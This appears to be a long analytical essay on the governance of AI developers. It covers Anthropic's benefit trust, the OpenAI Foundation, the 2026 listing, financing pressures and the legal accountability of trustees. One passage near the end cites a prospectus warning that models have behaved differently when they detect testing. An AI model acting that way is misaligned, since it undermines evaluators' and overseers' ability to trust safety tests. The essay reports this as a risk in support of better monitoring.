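|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 28% | 77% of votes |
| Tata Trusts | About 66% | A majority of votes and a third of the directors |
| Scott Trust | 100% | All votes |
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2% | All votes |
| Bosch's industrial trust | Almost none | About 93% of votes |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% at the conversion | Appoints all directors |
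| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |

Bosch, the German engineering company, is the most encouraging precedent for Anthropic. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its capital but doesn't vote. Since 1964, a separate body with almost no economic stake, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has cast most of the votes, and the company has grown into one of the world's largest car parts suppliers. So people can oversee a company for decades without earning anything from its shares. But Bosch's overseers have included former Bosch executives, who know the business far better than Anthropic's part-time trustees know AI. Another difference is that Bosch's main owner is a charity, which has less reason than a hedge fund to demand quick profits.

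Older foundations also usually received a mature company that could pay for its own growth. Thomsen and colleagues doubt that foundation ownership suits companies that can't fund much of their growth themselves. Anthropic's trust has to coexist with outside investors, whom many foundations never needed.

In the Danish cases, the founder is usually dead. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that foundation directors work hard partly because they see themselves as the founder's heirs, with a duty to continue what the founder built. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have to oversee founders who still run the company. Those founders might disagree with the trustees about what the company's mission requires, and they could threaten to resign.

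The biggest difference is in the overseers' goals. Danish foundations mostly exist to keep a company in business. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint manufacturer, lists continuing and developing the company as its first purpose and supporting good causes from the company's profits as its second. A foundation that has kept its company alive for a century has practiced nearly the opposite of what Anthropic's trustees may someday have to do. They may have to support a decision that puts Anthropic's future at risk, such as withdrawing its best model while competitors keep selling theirs.

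Long-lived companies can also do a lot of harm, which survival rates don't measure. Danish foundations have long been major owners, through their holding companies, of Scandinavian Tobacco Group, which makes cigars and pipe tobacco. Patient owners can help such a company keep selling tobacco for longer. Bosch would count as a success in a study of survival rates, but in 2019 German prosecutors fined it €90 million for negligent supervision because it had supplied engine control units with software that carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests.

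## Does outside control make capital harder to raise?

There is little sign so far that outside control makes capital harder to raise. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised more money than any earlier listing, at a price above the planned range, and buyers knew that a trust would choose most of the directors. OpenAI's investors insisted on changes to its structure in 2024 and 2025, but they mainly wanted uncapped returns and accepted that a nonprofit would keep choosing the board. Nobody knows what either company could have raised with an ordinary board. The bigger problem may be that the companies' need for money makes the overseers' job harder.

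### Why investors might pay less

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* argued that boards favour shareholders because only shareholders can replace them. If so, investors who give up the right to elect directors should expect lower profits and pay less for their shares.

Suppose a share would be worth $100 under a board that cared only about profit. If investors see a 10% chance that an outside controller will halve the company's value, perhaps by withdrawing its main product, they will value the share at $95 (0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $50), a discount of 5%.

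The discount shrinks if investors trust the controller, and it can vanish if they think the controller's caution protects them too. Suppose an AI accident would destroy the company, and the controller reduces the chance of one from 8% to 3%. If no accident happens, a share is worth $100 without the controller and $95 with it. Once the risk of an accident is included, the share is worth about $92 in both cases (0.92 × $100 and 0.97 × $95).

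Investors may also want the growth so much that they hardly care who controls the company. People who can't agree whether a company is worth $1 trillion or $2 trillion are unlikely to argue over a 5% difference. Buyers of technology shares often don't get control anyway. Outside shareholders at Meta and SpaceX can't elect a director against the founder's wishes, so many investors are choosing between control by a founder with a large stake and control by a trust with no stake.

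### Anthropic's record listing

Anthropic (2026) began marketing its shares on 10 November. Eight days later, it raised both the price and the size of the offering.

| | Plan on 10 November | Final terms on 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 |
| Class A shares on offer | 825 million | 980 million |
| Value of those shares | $58 billion to $64 billion | $81 billion |

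The banks that managed the sale then bought another 147 million shares under an option, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold some of their stock received the rest. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, paid another $26.0 billion for non-voting Class N shares at the same price. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

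The $83 offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports a valuation of $965 billion in its last private round, in May, so the company's value had risen 55% in six months. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 17% above the offer price. They fell almost to $83 the next day before closing at $88.91.

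Buyers could hardly have overlooked the trust. Anthropic described the trust's power over the board on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it also said it had "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". The first day's trading suggests that Anthropic could have charged even more for its shares.

But the listing doesn't prove that the trust cost nothing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. A governance discount might explain part of the gap, but so might the slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. Any discount could also be due to the founders' control of the general vote rather than the trust. And Axios had predicted in June that most institutions would in effect buy all the big AI companies. If they did, they weren't looking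 very closely at any company's governance.

SpaceX held the previous record. Its June listing raised $86.25 billion, including the banks' extra shares, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor guide. Investors put record sums into a company its founder fully controls and, five months later, into one with a trust. The two businesses are too different for the gap between their valuations to be much evidence about governance.

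The lack of an obvious discount isn't necessarily good news for safety, because investors who expected the trust to sacrifice a lot of profit should have paid less. They may think caution is good for business, or they may not expect the trust to do anything expensive. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. If the trustees decided that this was too dangerous, they would be opposing the plan that investors had paid for.

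Even if the trust did lower Anthropic's share price, the discount would have cost existing shareholders little. The company issued about 1.42 billion new shares in the listing and the private sale, roughly 8% of the total. If the trust lowered the price by 5%, Anthropic had to issue about 70 million extra shares, or 0.4% of the company. For a young company that sells a fifth of itself in each funding round, the same discount would cost its owners about 1% of the company every round.

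### Evidence from other listings

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, compiles data on companies that list with more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of US listings in 2025 had multiple classes, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

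Investors are willing to buy shares with weak votes, and on average those shares haven't done badly. But the controller in these companies is usually a founder, who loses money when the other shareholders do. A trust that has no stake and must pursue a purpose poses a different kind of risk. Strong companies are also better able to insist on weak votes for investors, so the companies that did so might have done well with any share structure.

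Ritter's returns measure how well buyers did after a listing, and high returns can even be a sign that the company had trouble raising money. Suppose two companies will each be worth $100 a share in three years. One gives shareholders weak votes, which investors dislike, so they pay $70 for its shares and $80 for the other's. The shares with weak votes return 43% and the others 25%, because the company with weak votes raised less money per share.

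Hershey's share price jumped more than 25% in 2002 when its controlling trust looked for a buyer. This is more direct evidence that a trust's control affects what investors will pay for shares, although news of a possible takeover raises the share price of almost any company.

### What OpenAI's investors objected to

OpenAI's investors attached conditions to their money. In October 2024, they invested $6.6 billion. According to press reports, they could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't become a for-profit company and remove the cap on their returns within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. If OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion.

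OpenAI's leaders wanted to remove the cap too. The company wrote in December 2024 that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Sam Altman said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong developers. Investors who could buy uncapped shares in a competitor had little reason to accept a cap at OpenAI.

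A cap on returns is a serious problem for investors in risky companies because they count on rare, enormous gains. An investor might see a 10% chance of getting back 50 times the investment and a 90% chance of losing everything, for an average return of 5 times the investment. A cap of 10 times would lower that average to 1, so the investor would be taking a huge risk just to break even on average.

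Nonprofit control doesn't directly reduce an investor's return when the company does well. It might make success less likely if the nonprofit delays products or dismisses a popular chief executive. But even if it reduced the chance of the big win from 10% to 9%, the average uncapped return would still be 4.5 times the investment.

Events in 2025 largely separated these two objections. OpenAI announced in May that it would drop the cap on returns and keep the nonprofit in control. SoftBank could have treated this as a failure to restructure properly, but it paid the rest of its investment by the end of December, after the conversion was complete. OpenAI then raised another $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026 and valued it at $852 billion. So investors insisted on uncapped returns but tolerated a nonprofit that appoints every director.

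Investors may still have cared about control. The conversion weakened the nonprofit's control of the business and let shareholders vote to remove directors, though with difficulty. SoftBank also had a strong reason to accept the nonprofit's remaining control, because it was buying at a $300 billion valuation when other investors were already buying at $500 billion. When the nonprofit used its power in 2023, investors quickly backed away from buying employees' shares. They may tolerate a controller mainly because they expect it to do very little.

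### Partners with contracts instead of votes

Amazon and Google lose little by holding Class N shares, which have no votes. The founders would outvote them anyway through their special share. An unaffiliated buyer of their shares generally receives Class A shares, which have votes, so Amazon and Google shouldn't have to accept a lower price when they sell. They also make money by selling computing power to Anthropic, and their contracts give them rights that ordinary shareholders don't have.

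Some of these contracts limit how much of Anthropic the partners can own. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports caps of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. But each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic from a partner that wants a bigger stake. Amazon held 14.6% after the listing, so either it waived its cap or the contract counts shares differently.

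The partners have also promised further financing, on conditions tied to their own business with Anthropic or to its growth:

| Partner | Further financing | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $10 billion, after it paid about $10 billion at the listing | Revenue targets, and terms in certain computing contracts |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
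| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion, after it paid $2.5 billion at the listing | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in total | Anthropic can use it only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment |

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Broadcom arrangement, which appears in the exhibits to the registration statement. The arrangement gives Anthropic no cash. Instead of paying rent, Anthropic gives Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. If Anthropic repaid nothing, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The rate is 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

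This is all normal for a company that buys equipment on credit. But because of Google's revenue targets, part of Anthropic's financing depends on Anthropic continuing to sell a lot of AI.

### How bills can restrain a controller

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, count another $213.8 billion in commitments that either depend on conditions or can end early.

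Suppose the trust's four directors hold back the model from the earlier example, which might help attackers break into power stations, for six months. Some customers move to a competitor, and Anthropic misses Google's revenue targets. Google can then defer its financing, even if it doesn't object to the delay or know the reason for it. Anthropic still owes the cloud companies the same minimum payments. The directors can foresee all this before they vote, and a director who is unsure how serious the attack risk is may find the financial forecast more convincing.

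The trust would still have its four seats and would not have lost a vote. This resembles the "amoral drift" that critics saw at OpenAI, but it can happen without anyone threatening to leave.

For now, Anthropic could easily afford such a delay. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. The listing added about $117 billion. Only $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026, so Anthropic could cover them more than three times over without earning anything, although it must also pay staff and other costs. In this respect the listing gave the trust's directors more freedom, because they can turn down revenue without endangering the company.

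The later years are more worrying because Anthropic's total commitments are about 3.6 times its cash after the listing. It needs years of high revenue, or more investors, to meet them. It can get out of the three large cloud contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. If the trust's directors want to be free to stop a model in 2029, they should ask about the contracts the company signs now.

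Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are easier to leave, but SpaceX can leave them too. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this is before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. Musk, whose own AI company competes with Anthropic, could therefore take away a lot of its computing power within months. But he has a good reason not to, because SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in revenue. Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power by December 2026, far more than the $1.25 billion in earlier reports.

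Anthropic's other suppliers would also suffer if they put too much pressure on it. Google owns more than an eighth of the company, and a cloud provider with half-built data centres needs a customer to fill them. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any of them has pressured Anthropic. But a trustee can't easily find out whether executives softened a safety proposal because they were thinking about next year's financing.

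### The money set aside for the public

Both companies have also promised part of their value to the public, which costs investors money even if the controller never interferes with the business. In October 2026, Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups, and names AI's effect on workers as one problem it could address.

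Anthropic's board "will determine the allocations and distributions" of this money until it approves a governance structure for the fund, according to the registration statement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The trustees have only indirect influence, through the directors they elect.

| | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stake | 5%, worth about $70 billion at the offer price | 26%, worth about $130 billion at the conversion |
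| Legal form | A company that Anthropic owns | A separate nonprofit |
| Who decides on spending | Anthropic's board, until it approves another arrangement | The Foundation's board |
| How the stake can grow | The board may add up to 2% for each 50% rise in the share price | A warrant for more shares |
| Power over the company | None | Appoints its directors |

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund differ in size, but their different legal forms may matter more. The OpenAI Foundation must use its assets for its charitable mission, and attorneys general can go to court if it doesn't. Anthropic's fund is a subsidiary, so the shares it holds haven't really left the company. Other shareholders bear the cost only when the fund gives away or sells those shares. Anthropic has promised not to use them for lobbying or political donations, but a future board would have broad freedom to decide their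 other uses.

The fund's stake could grow if Anthropic's share price rises. The first milestone is $124.50, 50% above the offer price, and the second is $186.75. The price has to be above a milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days. If Anthropic reached both milestones and the board added the full amount each time, the fund would have roughly 9% of the company.

This gives Anthropic's directors a milder version of the OpenAI Foundation's conflict between acting cautiously and having more money for charity. If a safety delay reduced the share price by 2%, the fund would lose about $1.4 billion that the board could have spent on charity. The trustees would lose nothing, but the directors they elect would have to consider that loss when deciding whether to delay.

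Anthropic's founders and employees have promised much more than the fund holds. The co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity were worth $112 billion at the offer price, and Inquisitr puts the fund, staff pledges and company matching together at up to $156 billion. The total of up to about $268 billion, or 18% of the company, would exceed the value of the OpenAI Foundation's equity in September. But the donors, rather than a public body, will choose who gets most of it.

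Charities that receive shares do not always control the votes. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote the Anthropic shares of two charities.

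## Who can hold the overseers to account?

Very few people can hold the overseers to account. According to the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust, only the company and some of its larger, longer-term shareholders can sue to enforce its terms. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise it. Shareholders of a founder-controlled company can sue a founder who gets rich at their expense, but not one who neglects the public. Members of the public generally can't sue any of these overseers for doing the job badly.

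Anthropic created its trust partly because the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't answer to the public. They now answer to the trustees, which raises the question of whom the trustees answer to.

| Check | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation | Founder-controlled company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the overseers | The other trustees, every year | The Foundation's own board | Only the founder |
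| Suing the overseers | The company and qualifying groups of shareholders | Attorneys general | Shareholders, mainly over self-dealing |
| Suing the company's directors for neglecting the public benefit | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Shareholders with 2% of the stock | Nobody, unless the company is a PBC |
| Official with a duty to supervise | None | Attorneys general | None |

Shareholders can also abolish Anthropic's trust, but reportedly only with 85% of the vote.

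### Who can sue over the balancing duty?

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits who can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against other interests. The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%.

$2 million buys about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's $83 offer price, or about 22,500 at the $88.91 closing price that Zinner reports for 20 November. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would have qualified at the offer price.

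Before Anthropic listed its shares, shareholders needed 2% of its stock to sue. That was roughly 350 million shares, worth about $29 billion at the offer price. None of the co-founders could have reached that threshold with their Class A shares alone, which number about 240 million each. OpenAI Group is still private, so its shareholders need 2%, or about $17 billion of stock at its March 2026 valuation. The Foundation and Microsoft own enough, but few others do. If OpenAI lists its shares, thousands of investors will probably be able to sue.

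The rule counts shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google could sue Anthropic's directors even though their stock has no vote in board elections. The trust could not, because its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the company and has no economic value. People who own no stock cannot sue under this rule, even if a model harms them. They might have an ordinary claim against the company for their injuries, but it would not make the directors weigh the public interest.

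Qualifying to sue is much easier than winning, because courts usually uphold a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested. Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director "interested" for this purpose, so a director with $50 million of Anthropic shares could vote to release a risky model and still count as disinterested.

Plaintiffs also have little to gain. In most suits of this kind, any damages go to the company, and it's hard to say what a company loses when its directors release a profitable model too early. Shareholders who think the directors gave up too much profit can point to a clearer loss. The rule therefore seems more useful to investors who want less caution than to those who want more.

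### What the court decided in *Drakes Landing*

Very little case law exists on these duties, although Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or plan to be. The most important recent decision is *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery issued on 29 July 2026.

The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was running out of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million if they could also convert what the company owed them into stock. As *Delaware Chancery* (2026) recounts, this would raise their stake from around 25% to nearly 85%. The other shareholders' combined stake would fall from three quarters to about 15%, so someone with 10% of the company would be left with about 2%.

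After a special committee of the board evaluated the deal, shareholders sued, alleging that the committee had breached its duties and that the lenders had helped it do so. But the shareholders accepted that the committee's members were independent and disinterested, which made it hard to overcome the legal protection for directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs). Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the court dismissed the complaint because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to do so.

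The court also ruled on the *Revlon* duty, named after a 1986 case, which normally requires the directors of an ordinary company to seek the best price reasonably available when they sell control of it. Wachtell Lipton (2026) reports that the court concluded PBC directors don't have to maximise value for shareholders in such a sale, and must balance shareholders' interests against the others.

Later courts don't have to follow statements that a court didn't need to make to decide a case. The protection for directors defeated the claims. The *Revlon* ruling supported that result, since a duty to get the best price would have given the plaintiffs another argument. The court also suggested that judges might examine PBC sales more closely than other decisions, under what it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* notes that the court never applied this test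 or settled what it would involve.

The court's widely quoted remark that directors of ordinary companies must focus solely on shareholder wealth did not decide the case either, because MPower was not an ordinary company. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, so Delaware's Supreme Court could still disagree with it.

For Anthropic, the decision gives the directors more freedom and makes them less accountable to investors. Suppose one bidder offers $1.6 trillion for the company and another offers $1.5 trillion with much stronger safety commitments. An ordinary board would struggle to justify taking the lower offer. Anthropic's directors could accept it if they had studied both offers carefully and had no personal interest in the outcome. But a board that chose the lower bid out of poor judgment would have nearly the same protection, as long as its choice was not absurd.

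### Who can enforce the trust's terms?

Suing Anthropic's directors does not directly affect the trustees who elect them. The trustees' duties come from the trust agreement, and Morley and colleagues say that two kinds of plaintiff can enforce it: Anthropic itself, and any group of shareholders who have owned a large enough percentage of the company for long enough. They do not specify the percentage or the period.

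Enforcing a trust, unlike changing it, requires a plaintiff to persuade a judge that the trustees broke its terms, for example by electing a director in return for a favour. Judges usually defer to trustees on matters of judgment, so a shareholder who sued merely because they disliked a director would probably lose.

Even so, the power to enforce the trust could matter a lot. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the charter, concluded that much of the shareholders' power over the trust would probably come from the right to enforce it, on terms that outsiders couldn't see.

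The more basic problem is that the people who can sue have the wrong incentives. Trustees could fail by being too strict, so that Anthropic loses money for no good reason, or by being too lax, so that it releases something dangerous. Large shareholders have an obvious reason to sue strict trustees, and they might have an argument, because the trust's purpose includes profit as well as the public benefit. Lax trustees would mostly harm people who have no right to sue them.

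Anthropic would be an odd plaintiff too. Its board would normally decide whether to sue. That takes four votes when all seven seats are filled, so at least one director elected by the trustees would have to vote to sue them. When one of the board seats that the trust fills is empty, as in October 2026, the three directors it didn't elect could force a tie. If Anthropic has kept its old rule, Dario Amodei could then break the tie in favour of suing, unless he had a conflict of interest. So the company could most easily sue the trustees when the directors they elected were no longer a majority.

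Some people might sue lax trustees. Under general trust law, a trustee can usually take a fellow trustee to court for breaking the trust's terms, although one who did so might not be reappointed at the next annual renewal. Charities could also become important shareholders if the co-founders give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged. A group of charities that cared about AI safety might then own enough stock, for long enough, to enforce the trust against trustees who had stopped doing their job.

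At a founder-controlled company, the courts mainly protect the other shareholders. In October 2026, the Court of Chancery blocked a change to the internet company Cloudflare's share structure before it took effect. The change would have preserved the two co-founders' voting control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that a special committee had acted to appease the founders. Although the ruling limited the founders' power, the shareholders were defending their own rights in the company and could not have used the same argument to stop Cloudflare from selling a dangerous product.

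### Attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often the public as a whole. American states therefore have their attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose. Two attorneys general supervise the OpenAI Foundation, and the 2025 agreements gave them extra rights to notice and information.

Attorneys general do take trustees to court. According to Analysis Group (2026), a consultancy that worked for the state's side, Delaware's attorney general sued the trustees of the Alfred I. duPont Testamentary Trust and the Nemours Foundation, a children's health charity, for breach of trust. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general helped to stop the sale of Hershey.

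Anthropic's trust has no equivalent supervisor. It is a purpose trust, but apparently not a charitable one, because its trustees have to help Anthropic combine its mission with the pursuit of profit, a purpose a charity couldn't have. Morley and colleagues don't mention attorneys general among those who can enforce the trust. The broad purpose that made the trust acceptable to investors therefore also left it without a public supervisor.

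Delaware's attorney general still has some power over Anthropic as a company, and can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its legal powers. Revoking the charter would be far too severe a response to trustees who skipped meetings or left a board seat empty. The attorney general can also enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, but these apply to Meta and SpaceX as well.

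Supervision by an attorney general has its own weaknesses. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise OpenAI, are elected, which gives some influence to voters in those two states but not to the rest of the public. An attorney general running for higher office might take action against a company because it is unpopular, or avoid acting against one that employs many local people. Most attorneys general also have few staff who could judge whether a model is safe. They are better placed to deal with a charity that gives up control of a business for less than it is worth than with a safety committee that asks the wrong questions about a test result.

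An attorney general doesn't depend on OpenAI for the job and loses no money if a model is delayed. No comparable official oversees Anthropic's trustees.

### What outsiders can find out

None of these people can act on what they don't know. In early October 2026, outsiders sometimes couldn't even tell which directors Anthropic's trust had chosen. The company's announcement of Chris Liddell's appointment didn't mention the trust, and loops inferred that the trust had elected him, since all the other seats were accounted for.

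Later that month, the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz still described the trust as opaque. Executives had been telling prospective investors about the company's fast-growing revenue and technology, but many of the trust's terms remained undisclosed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Not public in early October 2026 | The trust agreement and the Voting Agreement | The safety committee's 2024 founding document, its contract with the company, and the size of the Foundation's warrant |
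| Made public by a listing | The founders' special share, the limits on the "designated" board seat, the reported terms for ending the trust, and major supply contracts | Nothing yet, because OpenAI hasn't listed its shares |
| What outsiders still can't easily check | What the trustees advised, and whether management listened | Whether the company meets several of the conditions that the attorneys general set |

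As a listed US company, Anthropic normally has to report the arrival or departure of a director within four business days, so the trust can no longer leave a seat empty without investors noticing. Investors can also sue Anthropic if its prospectus misdescribed the trust in an important way. But these rules apply to the company, and as loops points out, the trust itself doesn't have to make public filings, so the trustees need not explain why they chose a director or refused to renew a colleague's term.

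The OpenAI Foundation files an annual tax return that the public can read, as most US charities do. Its agreement with California is also public, but most of the documents that govern the company are not. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because the law requires companies to publish so little.

Meta has been more open about its Oversight Board, which has much less power. The board has published the trust agreement behind it, including later amendments (Oversight Board, 2023). Anyone can see that Meta and other contributors to the trust commit that they "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts, which is weaker than a promise to follow them. Lawyers could check Anthropic's trust agreement for similar wording only if they could read it.

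Companies can also volunteer information. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses its progress in five areas, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting". Publishing such a report every year is more than Delaware law requires. But Anthropic chose the five areas and judged its own performance. The trust's commentary takes up only two pages at the end.

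### Why should these people decide?

Nobody outside a small circle chose the trustees, a deeper objection that more disclosure would not settle. The company picked the first five, and trustees have picked the rest "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it in January 2026. With four trustees in office, three of them could choose a majority of the board of a $1.5 trillion company. Popular AI argues that the company's structure gives a small group great influence over what Claude may be used for and who gets access to it, and that customers can't change this by buying a subscription or shares.

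Defenders can reply that the public didn't choose the investors or founders who would otherwise make these decisions either. Under an ordinary share structure, Amazon's 14.6% stake would give it far more influence than millions of small shareholders combined, and at SpaceX one man makes the decisions. Anthropic's trustees at least have no shares in the company, and their purpose requires them to consider people outside it.

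This reply is convincing as a comparison, but it doesn't show that trustees should choose their own successors. Outsiders could choose some of the trustees. Denmark's Royal Academy of Sciences appoints the board of the Carlsberg Foundation, and a scientific academy or a group of universities could do the same for one or two of Anthropic's trustees. This would bring in people who didn't need the existing trustees' approval, though it would not make the trust democratic. An outside body might also choose famous people with little time for the job.

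Governments could answer the objection more fully by passing laws that apply to every AI developer. Trustees would then have to make fewer decisions on society's behalf, though they would still have to judge cases that the law didn't anticipate.

Much depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, described their selection to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic can check whether a candidate owns its stock, but it's much harder to tell whether someone would remove a well-liked director during a crisis. All boards involve this gamble to some extent, but shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out directors who disappoint them, while Anthropic's trustees have to judge each other.

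### Would independent monitoring help?

Even trustees of excellent character can't act on a problem they haven't heard about. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Anthropic's governance can protect its promises but can't fulfil them on its own. Gadinis divides the work into writing rules, applying them to real decisions and monitoring the results.

Gadinis thinks Anthropic does well on the first two. In 2023, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety tests to what its models can do, and two rivals adopted similar policies within months. He also thinks it was clear about its reasons for limiting the release of Mythos. Monitoring is the weak point, because companies that discover a failure are often tempted to hide it. His examples range from the insurance fraud at Equity Funding in 1973 to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. In each case,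 insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did.

These are famous scandals, so they don't show how often companies hide their failures. But Anthropic's prospectus supports his concern. It warns that models have behaved differently when they detect that someone is testing them, and that the company doesn't monitor every deployment. Because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the company might also no longer understand how some of its systems work, and even honest executives could then mislead the trustees unintentionally.

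Anthropic is developing an arrangement for outside evaluation. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, even if its competitors don't. But it doesn't intend to slow the development of more powerful models unless the whole industry does.

How much the evaluators help will depend on who hires them and who reads their findings. Enron's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company and failed to stop the fraud. If Anthropic's executives can replace an evaluator who raises unwelcome problems, the evaluator may stop raising them. The trustees could instead hire the evaluators with money the company must provide, and receive their reports directly.

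In the earlier example of a model that might help attackers break into power stations, the trustees might not have heard about the test results until after the release. An evaluator who reported to them could tell them the same day. They still couldn't halt the release, but they could call their four directors before the board voted, rather than considering a month later whom to replace.

Investors could also check the overseers. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that they should test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a missed revenue target. They could ask how often Anthropic has delayed a model since it agreed to its financing terms with Google, and who made the decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. A written rule that sends the riskiest releases to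 the board would at least make it clear who is responsible for those decisions.

The simplest reform, proposed by loops, is to publish the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement in full. This costs almost nothing, and companies can black out any truly sensitive details. OpenAI could also publish the contract that gives the Foundation's committee its power over releases.

A more ambitious reform would give an outsider the right to enforce Anthropic's trust. The agreement could name a retired judge or a university, for example, and let them sue trustees who neglected the public part of the trust's purpose. Investors might dislike adding another party that could cause trouble and that they couldn't remove, but they may not be able to prevent it. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and the shareholders can amend the trust together. If the shareholders' consent requires only an ordinary majority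 of the general vote, the co-founders could provide it themselves, because they hold 50.1% of that vote.
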